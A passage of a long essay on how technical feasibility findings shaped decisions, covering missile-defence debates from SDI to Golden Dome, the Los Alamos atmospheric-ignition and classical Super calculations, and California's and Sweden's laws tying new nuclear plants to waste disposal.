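Four of the essays consider possible solutions. Better programming methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and they depend on experience with similar systems, which nobody had. Parnas had led a Navy project to demonstrate such methods on a real program. It began in 1977, was supposed to take two to four years, and was still unfinished when the essays were written. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a description of what it should do, requires a trustworthy description. The artificial intelligence of the time copied rules of thumb from human experts, but no human could reliably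 tell warheads from decoys in flight, and programs built from such rules tended to fail unpredictably.

The remaining option was to prove mathematically that the software was correct, but Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. This objection has weakened considerably since 2009, when an Australian team proved the correctness of the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines. His other objection, which still stands, was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a complete specification without knowing what the enemy would do.

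The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas. In their report of December 1985, they accepted that the designs then under consideration would make the software unmanageable, but blamed this on the designs' centralised structure. They argued that if small groups of weapons could fight more or less independently, engineers could test the groups separately and one error would not bring down the whole defence. This is a sensible reply to Parnas's points about size and complexity, but a much weaker one to the problem of unknown decoys, which could fool every group in the same way.

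Another reply is that Parnas set the standard too high, because a defence that stops most missiles might still deter an attack. But he took the standard from Reagan, who wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and an unreliable defence would not have done that. Some people wanted to keep funding the programme even if it never produced a defence, because they thought it would produce good research. Parnas devoted his eighth essay to this argument and answered that military funding of computer science was inefficient. But people who supported the programme for its research had no reason to stop when shown that its goal was out of reach.

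### Why physicists had a hearing first

Software was just as necessary to the defences of the 1960s, but it played a small part in the debate about them. The historian Rebecca Slayton explains why in *Arguments that Count* (2013), which compares how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defence. Physicists could use equations for radar, rockets and nuclear explosions to calculate what a proposed system would do. The government's science advisers knew by the 1950s that a defence would need very fast computers. But they had no accepted way to analyse how complicated programs fail, so they concentrated on the parts they could calculate.

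Some computer specialists campaigned against missile defence in 1969, but computing was not yet well established as a science, so officials could treat the specialists' claims about software as one opinion among others. By 1985, Parnas could appeal to nearly two decades of research on software engineering.

If Slayton is right, how much attention a danger gets depends partly on whether some discipline has agreed methods for estimating it, even though the danger can be just as real before those methods exist. Better methods did not guarantee results, however. Parnas had a much stronger professional basis than the campaigners of 1969, but they had the luck to join a dispute that the Senate nearly settled in their favour.

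### The physicists' report of 1987

Reagan's programme relied heavily on directed-energy weapons, which are lasers and particle beams that travel at or near the speed of light. Scientists disagreed so widely about them that the American Physical Society set up a study group, as Physics Today's *Executive Summary and Major Conclusions* (1987) recounts. In its 424-page report, published in April 1987, the group estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The Scientist's *APS* gives the range as factors of 100 to 1 million or more. Power supplies, tracking and other supporting technologies needed similar improvements, and the group expected it to take a decade or more of research just to decide whether such weapons could work.

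The conservative Heritage Foundation published a reply the same month. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, agreed that the physics was basically good but made several objections to the rest:

- The group had ignored kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it, and which the government could deploy in the 1990s.
- It doubted that a defence in space would survive an attack, without analysing Soviet forces or military tactics.
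- It treated very different kinds of beam weapon as if they all had equally far to go.
- It underestimated how fast the research was advancing.

The first objection was fair, because a finding about lasers does not rule out a defence that doesn't use them. Kinetic weapons face the decoy problem too, though. The last objection is less convincing now, since nobody has yet deployed a directed-energy weapon against ICBMs.

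Other critics checked the calculations, and Physics Today (1987) reported that one of them, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, had found a real mistake. The report's first conclusion gave the power of existing chemical lasers as more than 200 kilowatts, a hundredth of what was needed. The correct figure was more than one megawatt, about a twentieth of what was needed. The physicists had originally used the right number, but the SDI office changed it while checking the report for secrets. The office later relented because *Aviation Week* had printed the correct figure. The physicists then corrected the chapter but forgot the conclusion. Frederick Seitz, who chaired the SDI programme's scientific advisory committee, told Republican members of Congress that the report did not deserve serious consideration. Canavan was more careful, blaming the group's arithmetic and saying he wanted to make the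 report more accurate.

The mistake hardly affected the main conclusion, since a laser 20 times too weak is still much too weak. But the mistake gave supporters of SDI something specific to attack.

### Did the 1987 report cut the budget?

Congress was already cutting SDI before the physicists finished their report. According to Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, the administration asked for $4.8 billion for fiscal year 1987 and Congress cut this by 27% to $3.5 billion. That fiscal year began in October 1986, more than six months before the report. For fiscal 1988 the administration asked for $5.4 billion, and Scribner expected Congress to provide $3.9 billion or less, a cut of at least 28%. In June 1987, Physics Today described both houses as determined to cut at least $2 billion, or at least 37% of the request.

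So the physicists may have deepened the second cut somewhat, but Congress would probably have made a large one without them. Scribner also mentions members' anger at the administration's new interpretation of the ABM Treaty, which would have permitted more testing, and their falling confidence in the technology. Parnas and other critics may have contributed to that loss of confidence before 1987. The cuts were also measured against what Reagan requested. On Scribner's upper figure, the amount SDI actually received would have risen slightly from 1987 to 1988. Congress had stopped the programme from growing as planned, but it was still paying billions a year.

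The programme meanwhile moved in the direction Holmes had recommended. Around 1990 its managers favoured "Brilliant Pebbles", a plan for thousands of small kinetic interceptors in orbit. The Clinton administration dropped that plan in 1993, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the original threat.

### Deployment first, testing later

In the late 1990s the main worry became a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Stopping such an attack is much easier than what Reagan had proposed, and the new goal in effect worked around the findings of the 1980s. In 1999 Congress called for a defence against a limited attack. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and ordered the military to have a system in place by 2004.

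A government panel warned in 1998 that the missile defence programme was in a "rush to failure". To meet Bush's deadline, the Pentagon exempted the new system from its usual "fly before you buy" rule, which requires successful tests before purchase. The American Physical Society found that the military installed most of the interceptors before their design had succeeded in a single intercept test. Parnas had argued that nobody could test a missile defence realistically, and the government, at least for a time, went ahead with installation without completing the tests that were possible.

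The physicists' next study, published in July 2003, dealt with boost-phase defence, on which the administration wanted to spend more than $600 million in 2004. It concluded that no system the group examined would protect the country against even early solid-fuel ICBMs "for the foreseeable future". One expert quoted in Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) found it hard to see how supporters could continue after such a critique. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency replied that it still saw great potential in the technology.

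The work continued. Most of the requested money was for a laser mounted on a large aircraft, and the rest was for a fast interceptor rocket. The Pentagon cancelled its boost-phase rocket in 2009 and ended the laser programme in 2011, after spending billions of dollars. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, explained that the aircraft would have had to circle inside Iran to be close enough to its targets. The physicists' argument also centred on distance and time, so their analysis seems to have been right but to have taken six to eight years to prevail. The report's timing may have added to the delay. Peter Zimmerman, an adviser to Senate Democrats, told Physics Today that it would have led to hearings if it had appeared before his party lost control of the Senate in November 2002.

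### Iron Dome and the charge of overgeneralising

Supporters of missile defence have good reason to distrust these findings, because some missile defences work. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly destroys 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60% to 80% of the others. Anyone who had concluded from the debates of the 1980s that "missile defence doesn't work" would have been wrong about these systems, and many people would have died if Israel had acted on that conclusion.

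The American Physical Society answered this argument. Iron Dome's targets are simple rockets that travel at about 1 km a second, while an ICBM's warhead travels at more than 7. Iron Dome, Patriot and several other short-range systems also intercept missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work. Early claims of success can be unreliable too. During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot appeared to be shooting down Iraqi missiles, but congressional investigators later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few.

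The most important difference is how much failure people can tolerate. A defence that stops 80% of conventional missiles saves many lives. If it faced ten nuclear missiles, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

On balance, the critics' conclusion holds only for ICBMs. Successes against shorter-range missiles refute the broader claim about missile defence, and they probably help explain why the public and Congress find a national shield plausible.

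### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. He first named it after Iron Dome, then renamed it Golden Dome. The next month, the American Physical Society published its revised report, which covered only the threat from North Korea. According to the report, the capabilities of US defences were low even against that much smaller threat and would probably remain so for 15 years.

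The order calls for interceptors in orbit, which would get around the lack of suitable bases for boost-phase defence. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of reach of the launch site. The American Physical Society estimated that keeping one interceptor within reach of each missile would take about 1,600 in orbit if North Korea launched four liquid-fuel missiles together, and about 4,000 if it launched ten. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises these numbers to 2,200 and 5,500. The United States would therefore have to add 400 to 550 interceptors for each missile that North Korea added. These estimates are optimistic because they leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

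In May 2025 Trump announced that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and take three years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, had already estimated that the space-based part alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). A year later, the CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put a complete system at $1.2 trillion. About $720 billion of this was for 7,800 satellites that could engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). That comes to $72 billion per attacking missile. Each satellite would last only five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The CBO also warned that a full-scale Russian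 or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system, and that engaging a missile does not guarantee destroying it.

The CBO had to assume a design for these estimates, because the administration has not published one. A Space Force general complained to lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says that it will stay within $185 billion. He may be right if he builds something much smaller than the order describes. Secrecy helps the programme, since nobody can show that an unpublished design won't work. David Mosher, who was staff director of the physicists' 2003 study, now leads the CBO's national security analysis. He told senators on 29 September 2026 that his office had received its first briefing from the Golden Dome office only five days earlier.

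Supporters treat the weakness of the existing defence as a reason to build more. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* warns that even a moderate attack would overwhelm the present 44 interceptors, and gives this as one reason for urgency. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* predicts that North Korean and Iranian missiles will become as sophisticated as Russian and Chinese ones. It also calls for protection against limited nuclear attacks meant to intimidate the United States. If the goal is to stop limited attacks, the finding that a perfect shield is out of reach doesn't settle whether to build an imperfect one, which may still be worth having.

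Congress provided $24.4 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, and the administration requested another $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027. Almost all of both sums was to come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. Some senators now have doubts about the system itself. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that Angus King, an independent from Maine, concluded from the cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be left unprotected.

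In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill that would provide $9.4 billion, or a little more than half, of the money that the administration had wanted through reconciliation. The Republican-controlled committee objected that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success, but did not argue that the shield was infeasible (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). According to the committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*, moving such items into the regular defence budget is meant to make their funding stable and predictable. The bill also includes $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors.

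## Two calculations at Los Alamos: atmospheric ignition and the first hydrogen bomb design

American physicists twice calculated whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction. In 1942 the possible fuel was the Earth's atmosphere, and in 1950 it was the fuel in the only hydrogen bomb design they had. The answer was essentially no both times. The 1950 result gave them good reason to think that the design would not work, but the atmospheric result helped the work along because it ruled out a danger.

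### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Fusion joins light nuclei and also releases energy, but the nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they are extremely hot. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction heated enough air to start others, the whole atmosphere might burn.

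Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, while Hans Bethe worked on it separately. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced Teller. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the scare to very rough approximations in Teller's first equations. Compton and Oppenheimer were more cautious than Bethe and concluded that they needed further experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). They did not halt the bomb project in the meantime.

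The fullest early account of the physics is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast that energy would escape. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and heat the air around them. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". A fire can spread only if this factor falls below 1.

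Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic calculation, any two nuclei that touched would react, and all the energy would stay nearby. The energy gained per nucleus each second is then

½ N σ v Q,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another (2 × 10⁻²⁴ cm²), v is their average relative speed, and Q is 17.7 MeV. The ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is about 116 billion degrees, v is 1.9 × 10⁹ cm per second and the formula gives about 1.3 million MeV. Radiation would carry away about 1.6 times as much. The margin was larger at lower temperatures, but the three physicists found its decline "disquieting", as Wiescher,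 in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes them.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin for the end of the world, but no bomb could come close to creating these conditions. The heated region also has to be large, because otherwise the fragments fly out of it before they heat anything. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere with a radius of 57 metres. It contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits, so heating the nuclei alone would take

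(4 × 10³¹ × 15) / (5 × 10²⁶) = 1.2 million kilograms.

The first nuclear test, Trinity, used about 6 kilograms of plutonium (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). In such a large volume of hot air, the X-rays would drain still more energy from the electrons they hit on their way out.

LA-602 presents an infeasibility finding but leaves open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. As Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it also calls for further work because its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. LA-602 adds that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

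### What the physicists knew before Trinity

LA-602 can't have reassured anyone before the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, because it was finished thirteen months later. Before the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's wartime calculations. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, writes that these had demonstrated that ignition could not happen. Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded, pointing out that nobody could call ignition impossible without any measurements of nitrogen fusion. Teller seems to have held a similar view. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations. But Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so the comparison suited him.

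Most of the people at the test site weren't worried. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never occurred to him that morning, and that he worried instead about a component he had helped design. But James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

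The tests continued before anyone had gathered the missing evidence. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected to a planned underwater explosion because even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was hard to justify. The Navy went ahead that July, after the admiral in charge had publicly promised that the bomb would not turn the sea into gas. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, and that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. The temperature that had worried Teller was tens of thousands of times higher.

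### The "three in a million" story

According to a popular story, the bomb's builders knowingly accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In Kent's account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

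Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 only compares energy gains with energy losses, so it contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. The remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked something, and there is no sign that anyone estimated that risk. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had written earlier that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that he probably did say something of the kind. If Compton meant the figure literally, he was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting future generations.

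Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". This suggests that a credible finding of danger would have stopped at least one of the project's leaders, which is partly why the story comes up in debates about AI. However, Buck published the remark fourteen years after the test, when Compton had nothing to lose by it. The calculations did not show such a danger, so we don't know whether the government would have given up the bomb in the middle of a war.

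### The hydrogen bomb that would not burn

Teller's hydrogen bomb needed a fusion reaction that would spread. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) traces the idea to 1941, when Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and in principle a bomb could contain any amount of it and so be made as powerful as desired. In the design that historians call the "classical Super", a fission bomb would ignite one end of a container of liquid deuterium, and the burning would spread through the rest.

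By February 1944, according to Galison and Bernstein, people at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium in this design would lose heat too quickly to ignite. It would lose that heat through the same kind of collision between electrons and light that LA-602 later counted as extra protection for the atmosphere. Adding tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, would make ignition easier, as Konopinski had suggested at Berkeley in 1942. But tritium is very rare in nature, and a reactor needs one neutron to make each atom of it. The same neutron could make an atom of plutonium, which is about 80 times heavier, so making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 13 Trinity bombs.

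Because of these difficulties and the urgency of the fission bomb, the laboratory gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war. It became a major issue for American scientists only after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and some advisers called for a crash programme.

### The advisers' objections and Truman's order

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers about the Super that October. All eight who attended the meeting, including Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi, opposed an all-out effort. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) described serious technical problems. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, its behaviour was very uncertain, and only a full test could show whether it worked. But the advisers thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than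 even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

They therefore objected mainly to the bomb's consequences rather than its feasibility. Six of them, led by Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". They mentioned only in passing that it might prove impossible to develop. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon.

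The scientists' earlier changes of mind are also evidence against the idea that technical doubts drove their opposition. In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi and two colleagues told the government that fission bombs could probably ignite deuterium. Later that year Oppenheimer and Fermi opposed the Super on moral grounds. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer supported the Commission's efforts until September 1949.

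On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would try to develop the weapon. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and concluded that there was no choice.

### Sinking the design, then getting around it

Truman gave his order before the most damaging calculations were complete. In early 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the first moments of the Super's ignition by hand, while Françoise Ulam and others helped with the arithmetic. According to Fitzpatrick's *Igniting the Light Elements* (1999), their work showed for the first time how critical a problem tritium was. A simulation of the same problem on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, seems to have convinced nearly everyone except Teller and the physicist John Wheeler that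 there was no practical way to ignite the Super. Fermi and Ulam then calculated that even if the deuterium did ignite, the burning would probably die out.

The advisers had expected that theory could not settle whether a design would work. In this case theory nearly settled it, and the design failed in calculations before anyone had to build it. Nobody cancelled the programme. Truman had ordered a hydrogen bomb without specifying what kind, and Los Alamos kept preparing tests.

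In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem, which was to use a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Ulam suggested the compression and Teller proposed using the bomb's X-rays to produce it, though people still dispute how to divide the credit. Nuclei meet more often in compressed fuel, so more of them can fuse before too much energy escapes. The calculations about the classical Super remained valid, but they applied only to uncompressed fuel. A test in May 1951 confirmed that X-rays could produce the compression.

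### "Technically so sweet"

At his security clearance hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer explained why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could argue that they didn't want the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". If he was right, people could make the moral argument against the bomb while the design was bad, but no longer could once there was a good one.

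This is partly true. Oppenheimer and other former opponents supported the new design at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951, even though it made the weapon they had called genocidal much more likely. But his account also suited his defense at the hearing, because his opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him and technical doubts were safer to admit than moral ones. He told the board that the majority's statement of 1949 was less ethical in tone than Fermi and Rabi's, but the majority had also written that a super bomb should never be produced. He also did not give up completely after 1951. In 1952 he chaired a State Department panel that suggested postponing the first test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons, but the government rejected the idea.

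So the workaround weakened the opposition, but the opponents had lost the main decision more than a year earlier. The Soviet programme had more to do with their defeat. Problems with tritium and heat loss had helped keep the Super a low priority in 1944, when no rival had an atomic bomb. In 1950 those problems looked even worse, but the government pressed on. Even Fermi, who thought the bomb evil, reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop it if the Soviets did. The fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was reasonable, though the Soviet Union turned out to be behind. The device it tested in August 1953 used some fusion fuel, but the first full-scale American device was 26 times as powerful.

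The United States tested that device, called Mike, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three years and two days after the advisers' report. Mike weighed an estimated 82 tons, according to the National Security Archive (2015), far too much for any aircraft to carry. It exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times the force of Trinity, and destroyed the island it stood on.

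## Laws that tied new nuclear plants to a solution for waste

In the nuclear weapons programmes, no rule required anyone to settle a safety question before the next test. In the 1970s, lawmakers in California and Sweden passed rules of this kind for nuclear power. Such conditional rules forbid going ahead until somebody shows that a stated problem is solved, in this case radioactive waste. Permanent disposal was unsolved, but nobody had proved it impossible, and nobody has since. The two conditions looked similar, but California has not approved another nuclear plant, while Sweden went from six reactors to twelve within eight years.

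### Why disposal is hard to demonstrate

A reactor splits uranium nuclei, and the fragments stay in the fuel. One of the main fragments, caesium-137, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a thousandth is left after ten halvings, or 300 years. Spent fuel also contains plutonium-239, which takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity and 240,000 years to fall to a thousandth. Power companies keep spent fuel in pools of water and often move it later to steel and concrete casks. This is safe enough while somebody looks after it. Permanent disposal means putting the waste where nobody needs to look after it, and most countries prefer to bury it several hundred metres down in stable rock.

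Engineers can test the materials and calculate how a repository should behave, but they can't watch one for 100,000 years. Makhijani (2020), in a review funded by a company that wants to bury waste in boreholes, notes a general view that perfect isolation would be extremely difficult or impossible, and adds that the long periods make it intractable to demonstrate. Makhijani therefore uses "disposal" to mean reasonable confidence that a site will meet radiation standards. Whether an industry can satisfy a law on waste thus depends largely on the law's wording and on who interprets it. An industry might fairly soon satisfy a law that demands reasonable confidence, but nobody can ever satisfy one that demands certainty.

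### California's condition

In June 1976 Californians voted on a ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power, including plants already running. The legislature had passed some milder laws a few days earlier, partly to head off the measure, which lost by about two to one. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), an Independent Institute paper that argues for repeal, recounts that one of the milder laws amended the 1974 act that had created the state's Energy Commission.

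This law, *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code, bars the Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The responsible federal agency must also have approved the technology, and the Commission must report its finding to the legislature. The law exempts four reactors that were already under construction, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. All four started up in the 1980s.

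In 1978 the Commission concluded that it could not make the finding, and it has not done so since. San Diego Gas & Electric was then planning two reactors at Sundesert, near the Arizona border. The company asked the legislature for an exemption, did not get one, and gave up the project that year. The waste law blocked the project, but it may not have been the only obstacle, since opponents had also argued that the state didn't need the power.

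Two other utilities sued. Their argument was that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, so a state could not impose its own conditions. A district court agreed and an appeals court did not. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, for these reasons:

- Federal regulators control the safety of nuclear plants, but states have always decided economic questions, such as whether they need a new power station and of what type.
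- California said that its purpose was economic. Without a way to dispose of waste, storage might fill up and force reactors to shut down, which made nuclear power an uncertain investment. The Court accepted this explanation.
- Federal permission to build a reactor doesn't compel anyone to build it, so a utility can obey both governments.
- Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs".

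Two justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, would have let states refuse nuclear plants on safety grounds as well. But the majority let California keep its condition because the state had described the waste as a financial risk. A legislature that had openly imposed the same condition for safety reasons would probably have lost.

### How much did the law prevent?

*States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites the New York Times report on the ruling, which was headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". The headline was reasonable, because American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, but growth then slowed sharply, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered no more between 1978 and the late 2000s, in states with and without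 a waste condition.

Georgia had no such condition, yet its utilities finished two new reactors at the Vogtle plant about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and spent more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon on behalf of an environmental group, as saying that no California power company has had "the slightest interest" in more nuclear plants at such costs. Cavanagh is not a neutral source, but the national record supports him, since few companies outside Georgia wanted to repeat its experience.

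The law therefore seems to have stopped one project directly, and after that there were few if any proposals for it to block. It may also have deterred some proposals, because a company that knows it can't get a certificate has no reason to draw up plans. If demand had kept growing as it did in the 1960s, the condition would probably have mattered a great deal.

### The other states

After Rhode Island in 1974 and then California, twelve more states restricted new plants, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium* (2026). The lack of a federal waste repository was a primary reason, along with cost overruns and public fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The laws set different conditions. Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums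 101*, Oregon requires both a federal repository and a statewide vote, and Minnesota also has a condition about disposal.

Almost half of these states have removed their restrictions in the past decade. Wisconsin went first, in 2016, and Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia followed between 2017 and 2022. Illinois began easing its restrictions in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and its legislature voted to lift the rest in 2025. In April 2026, New Jersey ended a "de facto moratorium" dating from the 1970s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026).

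That left ten states with some kind of restriction, according to DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight with long-standing moratoria: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. The other two are Connecticut, which has partly lifted its moratorium, and New York, which still has a ban in parts of Long Island.

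None of the repeals followed a solution to the waste problem. The United States still has no repository for spent fuel and no agreed site for one. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the hope of attracting new industry. In a typical revision, Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with a requirement for a waste storage plan, which any utility can meet. Legislators kept the conditions for decades while few people wanted new reactors, and began to drop them once more people did.

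### Sweden asks for absolute safety

Swedish politicians supported nuclear power almost unanimously until the early 1970s. *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (Elam and Sundqvist, 2007) describes how government experts had assured the politicians that foreign plants would reprocess the spent fuel, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium, and would deal with what remained. A 1971 report stated that Sweden could postpone a solution for the waste without putting its nuclear electricity at risk.

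Sweden's Centre Party, originally a farmers' party, turned against nuclear power. In 1976 its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, promised to stop the expansion and became prime minister, but in a coalition with two parties that wanted more reactors. The coalition handled this conflict with the Stipulation Act of April 1977, which let the owner of a new reactor load fuel only after showing "how and where" the waste could go into "absolutely safe" final storage. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power could both accept this condition because they could still disagree about whether anyone would meet it.

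Six reactors were running and companies were building four more. Two of those were nearly ready, and each week of delay cost the owners $1 million to $2 million, according to *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (Rydberg, 1981). Jan Rydberg, a chemist who worked on the issue for both the industry and the government, adds that the companies wanted to show that the waste problem was solvable before most people became convinced that it wasn't. They set up a joint project called KBS, from the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety", and hired about 450 experts. The first report, KBS-1, was ready in nine months. KBS-1 and its successor together cost about $15 million, roughly the same as two to four months of delay.

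KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) summarises the design, which puts several barriers between the waste and people:

1. A foreign plant reprocesses the fuel and melts the waste into glass. Flowing water would need 3,000 years to dissolve a layer one millimetre thick.
2. After about 30 years of cooling, workers seal each steel cylinder of glass inside 10 centimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium. KBS expected the titanium to last at least 1,000 years and the lead at least 500 more, but counted on only 1,000 in total.
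3. Machines lower the canisters into holes in the floors of tunnels 500 metres down, and pack sand and clay around them.
4. The surrounding rock lets little water through and holds back much of what eventually leaks.

KBS calculated that even in the worst case, people living near the repository would receive no more radiation from it than they already did from nature. The second report, KBS-2, dealt with unreprocessed fuel and proposed copper canisters with walls 20 centimetres thick.

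### Was it absolutely safe?

Taken literally, the Act required proof of absolute safety, which no engineer can give. But the official explanation of the law warned against a "draconian" reading of "absolutely safe". Rydberg and a colleague, advising the government, took the phrase to mean that neither slow leaks nor extreme events would ever expose people to more than the internationally recommended dose limits. This replaced an impossible demand with a calculation that the industry could do. It was a sensible reading of a badly written standard, but it gave up what many of the law's supporters had wanted.

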